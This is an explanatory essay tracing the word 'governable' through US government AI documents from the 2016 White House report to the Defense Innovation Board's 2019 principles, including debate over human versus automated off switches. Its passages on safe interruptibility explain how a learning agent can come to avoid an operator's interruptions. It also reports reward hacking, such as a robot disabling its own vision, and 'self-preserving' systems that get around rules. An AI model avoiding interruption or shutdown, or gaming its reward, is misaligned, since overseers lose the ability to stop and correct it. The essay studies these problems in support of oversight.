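# How the word "governable" entered US government AI documents and what it came to demand

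## Three things "governable" can mean, and how a document creates a duty

US government documents have applied the word "governable" to artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2016. That month the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, called on practitioners to ensure that AI systems are "governable" but did not define the word. The Defense Department made it one of its ethical principles for AI in 2020. Civilian agencies worked under orders and guidelines with similar wording, such as "disengage or deactivate", and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum required "controllable" systems instead.

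The 2016 sentence left open what an engineer told to make a system governable should add to it. It could be a control for a human operator, a mechanism that halts the system, or a name on a form.

Ordinary English does not show which sense of "governable" the drafters had in mind, because two senses fit an AI system. In engineering, a governor is a device that regulates an engine, for instance by closing the steam valve as the shaft speeds up, while a governable people is one that accepts rule. An AI system is a machine that can exceed its limits, and it may also work inside an institution with rules and officials.

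### Three readings

A system might be governable because it has a human override, meaning a person can step in while it is running and replace or reverse what it is doing. This gives the person more control than only being able to stop the system. For example, a safety driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving car can then steer it.

A looser reading requires only that the system can stop, by whatever means. Disengagement takes a system off its current task, or out of a decision, but may leave it switched on. Deactivation switches it off. A drone in mid-air would fall if an operator deactivated it, but could fly home if the operator only disengaged it from its task. The system could also be stopped without a person, by a timer or a second program that monitors it.

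Accountability, by contrast, concerns people and offices more than machinery. It requires a named person or body to answer for the system's conduct, whether or not anyone could have stopped it.

A system can have one of these without the others. A survey drone that lands whenever it strays outside a mapped area has a means of disengagement, but if it carries no radio receiver, it has no human override. A program that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks has an override if any caseworker can set its ranking aside or shut it off. It still lacks accountability if a contractor trained it, one office bought it, another runs it, and no rule names an official who answers for the people it wrongly flags. With a missile that steers itself after launch and has no data link or self-destruct mechanism, the commander who ordered the shot is accountable for where it lands but cannot stop it.

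Most of the government texts also specify a trigger, usually unintended behavior, meaning behavior that the system's designers or users did not intend. Someone or something has to notice that behavior before the system can be stopped. The survey drone detects only one kind, straying outside its map, so it would keep photographing the wrong field if that field lay inside the map.

If a document doesn't specify which meaning of "governable" applies, whoever has to comply can choose. Naming a responsible official takes only a memo, while a dependable override takes hardware, trained operators and enough time for them to react. There is therefore some reason to expect that an undefined "governable" will come to mean whatever takes the least effort, at least where nobody checks.

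### How much force each kind of document carries

What a word requires also depends on the document it appears in, which can make the same sentence an enforceable command or only a hope.

A statute carries the most force. Once Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto, only another statute can change it, unless a court strikes it down. Congress can attach penalties, funding conditions or a right to sue. It can also put the content of a president's order into a statute. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a primer from the research service that works for Congress, gives the example of sanctions on Russia, which began in a series of executive orders. Once Congress had written them into law, no president could revoke them with a new order.

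An executive order is a president's written directive, mostly to officials. It has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, and it usually affects private individuals only indirectly. A later president can easily revoke it, as President Reagan did in 1981 with President Carter's 1978 order on the economic effects of new regulations. Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power, or refuse to fund it, but seldom does, probably because a president who likes the order would veto its repeal. Richards cites a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

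Presidential memorandums, the form of the June 2026 text, have the same legal effect as executive orders when they rest on the same authority. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title. However, presidents classify many of their national security directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), and some stay secret for decades after the administration ends.

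The September 2025 order that gave the Defense Department its second name shows the limits of an order. It lets the department call itself the Department of War in correspondence, ceremonies and non-statutory documents, but statutory references to the Department of Defense remain controlling until Congress changes them (Federal Register, *Restoring the United States Department of War*, 2025). *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (Freking, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the House voted for the change in July 2026, in a defense bill that passed by 216 to 212. A Senate committee approved a similar provision. On October 26, the Pentagon's spokesman was still urging Congress to put the name into law (EconoTimes, *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*, 2026). Defense Department was therefore still the legal name then, and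 official documents from late 2025 onward use a mix of the two names.

The renaming order also contains a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If an order with that clause requires agencies to keep their AI systems under control, a person harmed by one of those systems cannot sue based on the order alone. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies make rules and decisions, does not let courts directly review a president's own actions, but it does let them review what an agency does to carry out an order.

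Memorandums from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the federal budget and oversees agency management, turn statutes and orders into working instructions for agencies. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the office's 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI requires them to provide safeguards for human intervention and to pause or stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. They must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and publicly report and justify any waiver of the minimum practices. The pressure to comply comes from the budget office and from publicity. Such a memorandum places no duties on a company selling AI to private customers.

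The directive is the Defense Department's most senior standing document. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the current rulebook for the department's policy documents, confines directives to setting policy, assigning responsibilities and delegating authority. Except for the charters of offices, directives may be no longer than 12 pages and need the signature of the secretary or deputy secretary. Procedures go into instructions and manuals, which officials below that level sign. Publication is slow, with 160 working days allowed after a new document is drafted for a legal review and comments from across the department, including the inspector general's office. But the finished document typically assigns tasks to named offices, and a superior or an auditor can later hold them to those tasks.

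A directive applies only within the department, but it still binds the people there. Direction to the public or to other agencies has to go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the published collection of federal rules. Metzger and Stack (2017), in *Internal Administrative Law*, describe internal directives and guidance as a body of law, and as the critical means of shaping officials' discretion and holding them accountable inside agencies. On that view, a duty can be real even if no court enforces it, but someone inside the agency has to check that officials comply.

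The secretary of defense can set policy much faster by memorandum, the form that the Defense Department used for its AI principles in 2020. The 2026 rulebook exempts these memorandums from the process for directives, but they bind subordinates like any other order from the secretary. The form does not require the secretary to name a responsible office or ask the inspector general for comments, and the public can read a memorandum on the department's policy website only if an official has separately approved its release. A secretary can fill these gaps in the text of a particular memorandum, but if the text does not assign responsibility, nobody in particular has to carry out the policy.

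A voluntary framework offers a method that anyone may use, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. The main example for AI is the risk management framework published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Agency guidance has a similar status for people outside the agency. The Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance* describes guidance documents as not legally binding on the public. According to a Yale Law Journal note, *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, agencies can issue guidance quickly and in volume because it is exempt from most of the procedure for rules that have the force of law, and in return they may not use it to establish a "binding norm". A contract or an order can still require a company or an agency to follow a framework, but the duty then comes from the contract or the order.

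An advisory report can only persuade. The 2016 report came from a subcommittee that the council had chartered that May to coordinate agencies, give technical and policy advice, and monitor the development of AI. The report said that practitioners "must" make systems governable, but practitioners include people in companies and universities whom the subcommittee had no power to instruct. An agency that ignored the sentence would have broken no rule. Such a report has an effect only when officials with more authority adopt its ideas or vocabulary.

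### Five questions for any text

Force and wording are separate matters. A statute that required "governable" AI and stopped there would bind a great many people and leave them guessing, while a voluntary framework might specify a shutdown test down to the second. Five questions help to sort the texts that created a checkable duty from those that did not:

1. Who must act? "Practitioners" is a weak answer and "the program manager" a strong one, because an inspector can find the program manager.
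2. What ability does the text require? This is where the three readings come in: a human override, some means of disengagement or deactivation, or an official who answers for the system.
3. What triggers its use? A system may have a perfectly good off switch and no rule about when anyone should reach for it.
4. What evidence shows compliance? It could be a test result, a log, a signed review or a published inventory. Without any of these, compliance is whatever the responsible office asserts.
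5. What follows from a breach? The system might have to come out of service, or an official might lose the authority to use it. Often the text provides for nothing.

An invented clause for an uncrewed aircraft could answer all of them: "The program manager shall ensure that an operator can take manual control within two seconds, and that the operator does so whenever the aircraft leaves its planned route. The manager shall demonstrate this in a flight test, and shall not field the aircraft until it passes." The flight test provides evidence beyond the manager's word that the control works, and the planned route makes it possible to establish afterwards when the operator should have stepped in. If the clause required only that the manager "ensure that the aircraft is governable", the manager would still have a formal duty, but could report having met it either by building the override or by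 merely putting a name on a form.

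## The 2016 White House report: a word without a definition

The White House produced the report in about five months. In May 2016 it set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence within the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science and technology policy across the executive branch. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a scientist at NIST, chaired the subcommittee. Its members represented twenty departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, and seven offices that serve the president directly. Felten also took part in the 2019 consultations on the Defense Department's principles.

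Felten's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), held five public workshops between late May and early July, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. The workshops covered law and governance, AI for social good, emerging topics and their benefit to society, safety and control, and social and economic effects. In June OSTP invited written comments of up to 2,000 words each. The White House (2016) published the 161 responses that September.

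At the first workshop, in Seattle, Felten described the government's aim without using the word "governable". MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016) quotes him as saying that the government was nowhere near broadly regulating AI, and that the challenge was to ensure that AI "remains safe, controllable, and predictable as it gets smarter". Ryan Calo, a law professor who helped organize the event, wanted the government to use means other than regulation, such as coordination among agencies and its power as a buyer. Another speaker, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was more concerned with responsibility and argued that "My robot did it" was not an excuse.

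The workshop most relevant to the word "governable" took place on June 28 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The university's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported that many technical leaders saw a lack of confidence in the safety of AI systems as the main limit on using them. People needed to know that the systems would operate "in a safe and controlled manner", for example when a driverless car passes through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. Machine learning makes such assurance harder because a system that learns changes its own behavior. Assurance is harder still when several learning systems from different developers interact.

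The four public panels listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) covered applications and safety requirements, algorithms and their evaluation, mathematical models, and systems engineering. Speakers came from universities, Google, Microsoft, Uber, the National Security Council and the Defense Department's research agency, among others. No panel title mentioned human operators or emergency shutdown. The organizers seem to have been interested mainly in the control that engineers establish beforehand, by gathering enough evidence that a system will behave as intended.

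### Where the word stands

"Governable" appears only twice in the finished report, in identical sentences near the end of the executive summary and in the conclusion. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that practitioners "must ensure that AI-enabled systems are governable". The same sentence also demands transparency, good teamwork with people, and behavior that stays in line with human values. The Council used much weaker language in the next sentence, writing that researchers and practitioners have already increased their attention to these challenges and "should continue to focus on them".

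The grammar is a small clue to what "governable" means. Semicolons separate the four demands and an "and" comes before the last, so they read as a list rather than as one demand with three explanations. If so, "governable" means something other than transparency, teamwork or shared values, and the most likely remaining meanings are control and accountability.

The choice of "practitioners" points weakly toward control. The report doesn't define that word either, but its introduction to machine learning describes the practitioner as the person who chooses a model, divides the data and trains the system. That person can build in a way to stop the system, but usually can't decide which official will answer for it at an agency that later buys it. Elsewhere, though, the report says practitioners "in government and business" should consider long-term ethical questions, and that group could include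 managers.

None of the report's 23 recommendations contains "governable", and none asks for an override, a shutdown mechanism or a named official who answers for a system. The nearest ones are these:

- Recommendation 16: federal agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals should take extra care to ensure that it is effective and fair, and should base this on verification and validation.
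- Recommendation 19: AI and safety professionals should work toward a mature field of AI safety engineering.
- Recommendation 23: the government should complete a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Because of this omission, nobody could check whether practitioners had made their systems governable. By contrast, several other recommendations gave an identifiable body something to do. Recommendation 15, for example, asked the Executive Office of the President for a report on automation and jobs by the end of 2016, and anyone could check in January whether it existed.

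### "Safe and controllable" in the body of the report

The subsection on safety and control in the body of the report uses the adjective "controllable". It also contains a firmer rule than the sentence on governable systems. If practitioners lack "justified confidence" that a system is safe and controllable, meaning that its release would not carry an unacceptable risk of serious harm, the system "cannot and should not be deployed".

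This rule sets a condition for deploying a system, but it does not provide a way to stop one that is already running. A delivery robot might do so well in testing that everyone has justified confidence in it, and go into service with no button that halts it. Another robot might have an excellent emergency stop but behave too erratically to be released. A strict reviewer could refuse to call any system controllable unless a person could halt it, but the text would equally allow a reviewer to accept good test results.

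Measured against the five questions from the previous section, the two sentences compare as follows:

| Question | "Governable" | "Safe and controllable" |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Practitioners | Practitioners |
| What ability? | Not stated | Control, undefined |
| What triggers its use? | Not stated | Not stated; the check comes before deployment |
| What evidence? | None | "Justified confidence", with no particular test |
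| What follows from a breach? | Nothing | The system should stay out of use |

The report acknowledged that testing has limits. It described the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world", where a system meets situations its designers did not anticipate. It also described a photo-captioning model that gave some dark-skinned faces a racist label, although it had been accurate on a high percentage of photos in testing. Someone might need to stop a running system in such cases, but the remedy the report discussed was more extensive testing, including checks by people who would recognize an unacceptable caption. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, had argued at the Pittsburgh workshop for listing many possible bad outcomes and writing specialized tests to rule them out.

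The technical problems that the drafters chose to quote have a similar slant. They came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken in Pittsburgh. The paper uses the example of a cleaning robot that might:

- knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster;
- disable its own vision so that it finds no messes;
- need more checking by people than they have time for;
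- try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet;
- apply habits from a factory floor in an office, where they are dangerous.

None of the five problems is about whether the robot would let someone switch it off.

The report's case study of vehicles is the closest it comes to discussing how to stop a system already in use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, can recall vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk, and the report cites an analysis of how the agency could use its existing tools to get unsafe automated vehicles off the road. A recall is a slow kind of deactivation that works through the manufacturer, so it can't help a passenger whose car is about to crash.

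### Accountability and "meaningful human control"

The report discusses accountability in a subsection that also covers justice and fairness. Its examples are mostly decisions about people, such as bail and sentencing decisions in which some judges use risk scores. One workshop speaker compared AI to an administrative agency. Legislators delegate authority to an agency because of its expertise, but they constrain it with due process, oversight and limits on its powers. Some speakers wanted a similar theory for decisions delegated to machines.

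This is a promising idea, and it would have given "governable" a fairly definite institutional meaning, but the report did not connect it with the word. The methods it then described were technical: observing a system in real use, feeding it invented inputs to see how it reacts, publishing details of its design, and making its results easier to interpret. These methods help outsiders find out what a system does and why, but they do not settle who is accountable when it does something wrong.

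The report's section on weapons says that some countries in the international debate on autonomous weapons focus on "meaningful human control", which it calls "an undefined term". It gives the American priority as ensuring that every weapon system complies with international humanitarian law, and summarizes the Defense Department's 2012 directive, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. Two pages later, the report itself uses "governable" without defining it.

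### What the public and the research planners proposed

The report does not credit anyone with the word, and it is unclear where the drafters got it. Some of the public responses directly addressed stopping a system, but used other terms. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces excerpts from these responses. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had also submitted comments.

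One excerpt came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research center at Oxford, which proposed interruptibility as a research topic. A system that learns by collecting reward for its task may lose reward whenever someone interrupts it, so it has an incentive to resist. A cleaning robot might learn to stay out of the room where its owner usually switches it off. A system is safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it to avoid or seek them. The institute wrote that solving this problem would ensure that people could halt even highly capable systems in an emergency. A private citizen put the worry more bluntly in the response file, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asking readers to imagine a machine that understood it could be turned off and did not want to be.

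The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, raised speed and scale as another obstacle. In high-speed financial trading, software already made decisions faster than people could monitor them. The association suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings so that people could oversee and control the systems. Speed matters for human override because an override is of little use to someone who has no time to react.

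Other respondents doubted that such a problem existed. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI rest on a misunderstanding. It wanted scrutiny of people who might misuse AI or make mistakes with it, which is closer to asking for accountability than for an off switch. Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, warned policymakers against "alarmist narratives". The council reported that commenters generally opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice.

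The report adopted part of what the safety researchers had asked for. Two of the four topics the Oxford institute had listed, reward hacking and scalable oversight, are among the five cleaning-robot problems that the report quotes. The report does not mention interruptibility, another of the four.

The companion research plan addresses override more clearly than the report does. A task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the intelligence agencies' research arm prepared the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) to guide federally funded research. Its safety strategy calls for assurance that a system will operate "in a controlled manner", but the word "governable" does not appear there, in the executive summary, or in the strategies on human-AI collaboration,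 ethics and standards.

In a passage on trust, however, the task force wrote that the complex systems people trust, such as the manual controls of vehicles, tend to be "recoverable (the user can recover control when desired)". That is close to a definition of human override, but the task force was describing trusted systems and did not require this of AI. The plan also explains why a person cannot always take over. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act largely on its own, and some functions in a nuclear reactor's control room need a very rapid response.

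Several of the plan's other ideas need no human at the controls. The task force described two designs, one in which a separate program monitors and assesses the main system's actions, and another in which logical constraints restrict what a robot can do. It cited a 2007 technical report by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, for the second. This is governing in the engineer's sense, in which a component inside the machine keeps it within limits. The task force also wanted research on self-monitoring for systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and on ways to confine such systems while people evaluate them.

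Later editions built on this text. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, links the 2019 edition of *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* to President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI. NITRD's *2023 Update* combines relevant passages from both earlier plans with new material, including a ninth strategy on international collaboration. The officials who prepared it judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid. Safe and controlled operation therefore remained a research goal, and the plans did not make it a duty for agencies or companies already using AI.

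### Which reading fits best

Early reactions mostly focused on other parts of the report. MIRI called it "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI also quoted the council's view that concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, but did not comment on the demand for governable systems. Two days after the report's release, Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) noted that the administration had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and was not pushing for broad regulation.

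Human override fits the report worst of the three readings. The report looks forward to fully automated cars and defines an autonomous aircraft as one controlled by a machine instead of a human. Such vehicles could still have an emergency control, but if the drafters had wanted a person to be able to take over every AI system, they would probably have said so when discussing vehicles.

It is more plausible that "governable" meant able to be disengaged or deactivated by any means. Felten had spoken of "controllable" AI in May, the Pittsburgh workshop was about control, and in this sentence the drafters ask practitioners to give their systems a certain property. But this reading depends on "governable" meaning the same as "controllable". The drafters used "controllable" in the body of the report and chose "governable" for the two places where busy readers were most likely to look.

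"Governable" was probably meant broadly, for systems that people and public institutions can keep within acceptable limits through testing, oversight and existing law. That meaning covers both control and accountability without requiring either. The related noun appears in the title of the chapter that contains the subsections on accountability and on control, "Fairness, Safety, and Governance", and in the name of the Seattle workshop on legal questions, "AI, Law, and Governance". This evidence is thin, since staff from many agencies contributed to the text and one of them may just have wanted a fresh word for the summary. If the broad reading is right, the report's most prominent demand was weaker than the rule in its body that developers should not release a system unless they can show it is controllable.

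## The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 proposal: the word becomes an engineering requirement

In October 2019, three years after the White House report, the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, proposed a definition of "governable." A governable AI system should have certain abilities, including a way for a person or a mechanism to disengage or deactivate it. Under that definition, naming an accountable official was no longer enough, though the definition left open whether a human must be able to stop the system.

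### The board and its study

The board's members came from universities and from companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft (Defense Daily, 2019). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) traces the study to a revolt at Google, where some 4,000 employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. Google did not renew the contract. Defense Department leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's engineers and, by Klare's account, commissioned the study to show that the department would use AI ethically.

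The request came in July 2018 and the work took 15 months, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). A working group from about 25 organizations, mostly inside the department, met monthly to help. In early 2019 the board held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and public sessions at the last two. The Department of Defense's *Public Comments* (2019) lists submissions from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Arms Control Association and employees of defense contractors, among others. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians examined the draft for operational problems. The board also tested it in a tabletop exercise and in a classified "red team" session, in which participants play the adversary.

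According to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, the board started with 25 draft principles and kept five: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" carried over the standard of appropriate human judgment from the department's 2012 weapons directive. The board's short main report, *AI Principles*, states the five principles, and a supporting document of more than 70 pages explains them. Heather Roff, a researcher attached to the board for the project, wrote the supporting document with members of the board's science and technology subcommittee.

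The board did not explain where it found the word "governable", though it explained two other word choices. It used "traceable" to match principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had issued that May. It avoided "fair" because the Defense Department wants an unfair advantage over its adversaries. Appendix V of the supporting document, the natural place to credit a source, surveys AI principles from governments, companies and civil society. It credits no source for "governable" and does not include the 2016 White House report in its list of examples.

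The links to 2016 are circumstantial. Besides Felten, the board consulted Dario Amodei, who had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop, and Jason Matheny, who had helped lead work on the 2016 research plan. The passage on governable systems cites a talk that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz gave at the same workshop. The drafters knew some of the 2016 material, then, and someone they consulted may have suggested the word. But they cite Horvitz on how AI systems fail, not for the word, and an engineer could easily arrive at "governable" without help. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* reported that Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, told the October meeting that in his experience "of trying to govern these systems", they had found "very tricky ways around the rules".

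### The fifth principle, clause by clause

Under the principle's first clause, the department's AI systems should "fulfill their intended function". The rest of the principle depends on this clause, because nobody can call a behavior unintended without some record of what the designers and users intended. Part of that record comes from the fourth principle, "reliable", under which systems should have an explicit, well-defined domain of use.

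The proposal next calls for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". The word "unintended" matters in a military text because weapons are supposed to do harm. A footnote extends "harm" beyond injury to people to include damage to the department's equipment, communications, and ability to conduct operations or make decisions. A program that floods a headquarters with false alarms would count as harm even if nobody got hurt.

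To detect unintended harm, a system needs some model of its surroundings and of its own part in them. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) judged such a model to be beyond the AI of the time, and added that unintended consequences are by definition hard to predict.

The third clause requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. Disengagement alone satisfies it because of the "or", although that might not be enough for a program that has begun to alter its own software.

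The trigger is "unintended escalatory or other behavior" by a deployed system. Taken literally, "or other" makes "escalatory" unnecessary, since any unintended behavior qualifies. The drafters probably kept the word because escalation was the danger they most wanted engineers to think about. Klare writes that the principle particularly concerned arms control specialists because it bears on whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, above all a nuclear one. The trigger applies only after the behavior occurs, so the clause doesn't cover cases where an operator merely suspects that a system is about to go wrong.

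### "Human or automated"

The draft that the board took into its public meeting at Georgetown University on October 31 asked for systems with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehaved, according to FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*. The governable principle did not mention humans, and grammatically the ability belonged to the AI system itself. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good* (2019) read it that way and said that the software had to be able to stop itself.

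Hillis objected. He said that AI systems can behave in ways their designers find very hard to predict, and that some of this behavior is "kind of self-preserving". He wanted an explicit principle that a human could reliably deactivate every AI system in the department. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that deliberations "swirled around" what they call the off switch question. Schmidt then proposed a compromise that would let either a human or an automatic system deactivate the AI. The board unanimously approved the final text, which calls for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

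Hillis had asked that humans be able to stop every system, but the amended clause accepts an automatic stop instead. A missile that shuts itself down when a timer runs out satisfies the clause, even if no person can stop it after launch.

Other members did not seem to see this as a loss. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, told reporters that conventional software with predictable rules could monitor a less predictable AI system, or that a hardware cut-out could make certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense drew a comparison to the interrupter gear on old fighter planes, which kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way. Michael McQuade, the Carnegie Mellon vice president who led the project, said that whether a machine or people deactivated the system was "probably not as relevant" as the principle that it should happen.

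McQuade's view is reasonable where designers can specify the danger in advance. Interrupter gear works because its designers know where the propeller is. Such a mechanism helps much less with the problem Hillis raised, which was behavior that nobody had predicted. An automatic cut-out catches what its designers thought to forbid, while a person watching may notice that something is wrong without having a rule for it. But a person may not have time to notice anything. The board's main report quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, on decisions that might take "seconds and microseconds". These considerations favor having both kinds of stop wherever feasible, and the board could have said so. Because it wrote "or" instead, a program manager could install only the cheaper one.

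Observers disagreed about what the board had decided. C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, reported that the amendment emphasized giving humans a way to deactivate a system. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* concluded nearly the opposite, that the board had accepted an off switch that might have to work without human intervention. Both readings fit the text, and Schmidt's remarks did not settle the matter. He told the meeting that there was a line that "should not be crossed", which he described as human control and human responsibility, but the wording he had proposed allowed a system without a human stop. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported that when Shanahan explained the version the department adopted in 2020, he said only that there had to be "a way to disengage or deactivate" a system.

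### What engineers were supposed to build

The supporting document has about three pages on how to make a system governable. In them, the board assumes that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and therefore recommends that designers catalogue possible failures, with the type, scale and likely harm of each. Its examples include manipulation by an enemy, influences that the designers left out of their model, the system's ability to modify itself, and mistakes that arise when people and machines work together. The board also recommends that designers record features that affect a system's safety, such as how it interacts with other systems and how far anyone can supervise it.

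In the system's architecture, isolation means that engineers can cut off a failing part so that the fault does not spread, and graceful failure means that a damaged system loses its functions gradually instead of collapsing. Roff called governability a "failsafe" in her interview with Defense One and said that it should also guard against the unintended consequences of shutting AI programs down. Suppose a fuel-forecasting program feeds three others, which schedule trucks, flights and repairs. If an operator switches off the forecaster because it has gone wrong, the other three may keep working from old numbers. A well-designed system would notify the other programs or fall back on a simpler forecast.

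The board also wanted systems to detect when they were operating outside the domain they were built for. A program trained to recognize vehicles in the desert might flag its results on pictures of snow as uncertain. Depending on the task, it could request guidance from a human operator or halt. In a footnote, the board relaxed this recommendation for mature, low-risk uses.

A system can hardly detect that it has left its domain of use if its designers could not define that domain. The board partly conceded this problem in its discussion of reliability, where it wrote that defining the domain "can be incredibly difficult" for systems that keep learning after deployment. Self-monitoring may therefore work worst for the systems that need it most.

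The board wrote that the department should not use a system if operators and users foresee that full deployment may lead to unintended harm. The body of the 2016 report has a similar rule about systems that nobody can show to be safe and controllable, but the board put its rule in the explanation of "governable" itself.

### Safe interruptibility

The board's most technical suggestion is that engineers should design systems, "where appropriate", to permit safe interruptibility. The idea comes from a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, and applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Interruptions should not teach the program to avoid or seek them, an aim the Future of Humanity Institute had also put to the White House in 2016.

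A hypothetical robot delivers parcels either through a corridor or by a longer route around the building. It earns 10 points for each delivery through the corridor and 6 for each delivery by the longer route. On half of its trips through the corridor, an operator makes it turn back, and it earns nothing.

Sarsa, a standard learning method, values a choice by what happened after it. On average, entering the corridor brings 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. That is less than the 6 points for going around the building, so the robot learns to go around, where the operator never interrupts it, even though nobody programmed it to evade the operator.

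Another method, Q-learning, keeps a separate estimate for every action in every place. Inside the corridor, "go on" is worth 10 and "turn back" is worth 0. When the operator forces the robot to turn back, the resulting zero counts only against "turn back", which was already worth 0. Q-learning values entering the corridor by the best action available there, regardless of which action the robot took, so entering is still worth 10. The robot therefore keeps using the corridor, and the operator can keep interrupting it.

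*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, attributes this result to the interruption overriding the agent's action instead of holding the agent in place. If the operator let the robot choose "go on" and then ended the trip, the zero would lower the value of "go on" to 5 under Q-learning too. The paper also includes an environment with a button that disables the interruption, and a safely interruptible agent has no reason to press it.

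The robot also has to complete the corridor route often enough to learn that it is worth 10 points. If the operator always turned it back from the start, it would never learn this. Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition therefore lets the probability of interruption approach certainty only as learning proceeds, and a policy counts as safely interruptible if the agent still learns the best behavior for the task without interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by El Mhamdi and colleagues, sets out these conditions and extends the idea to several agents learning side by side. A rival proposal, *Enter the Matrix* (2017), would have the interrupted agent believe that it is still working and earning reward.

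The board cited the first two of these papers and thought the extension to many agents especially relevant to military use. Its summary, that agents can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions, is fair, but the theory covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. It depends on a working switch, a signal that gets through, and an operator who notices the trouble in time. It also helps little with a system whose developers freeze its learning before deployment, since such a system learns nothing from interruptions in the field. Safe interruptibility makes an existing override more dependable for one family of systems, and the board's phrase "where appropriate" left engineers to decide when they needed it.

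### The stock exchange comparison

The board's best-known image for stopping a system, the circuit breaker, appears under the first principle, "responsible", not under "governable". The passage is about decision makers who need "off-ramps", ways to step back from using force. Political and diplomatic off-ramps take time to arrange, and AI systems reacting to an adversary's systems might escalate a conflict before anyone could arrange one.

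The Defense Innovation Board described the circuit breakers that the Securities and Exchange Commission introduced in the stock market. They halt trading when prices hit preset thresholds, which gives people time to work out what is happening. The board suggested three military counterparts: limits on the type or amount of force a system may use, the separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and several layers of authorization for some operations.

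The comparison supports including "automated" in the phrase "human or automated", because a trading halt would often come too late if it depended on an official noticing the crash. The comparison also shows that automation can serve human control, since the machine stops first and people then decide whether to resume.

However, an exchange has two advantages that a military lacks. It can halt all the traders in its market at once, so nobody gains by continuing. A circuit breaker on an American system stops only the American side, and a commander might hesitate to install one that an enemy could trigger deliberately. An exchange can also measure prices, while there is no agreed way to measure escalation. The board's suggestions partly avoid the measurement problem, since a cap on force does not require the system to recognize escalation. But a cap limits the damage without necessarily stopping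 the system.

### Footnote 85

The board came close to requiring a complete off switch. In footnote 85 of the supporting document, attached to the fifth principle, it wrote that it was "worth discussing" whether the department should design AI systems that it can disable completely. It then explained why it had not asked for this. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may behave differently from conventional ones, for example in a "flash crash", a sudden collapse like those that occur when trading programs react to one another.
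2. The department might already use some non-AI systems that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point.
3. A rule that it must be able to disable AI systems completely would set a higher bar for AI than for those systems.
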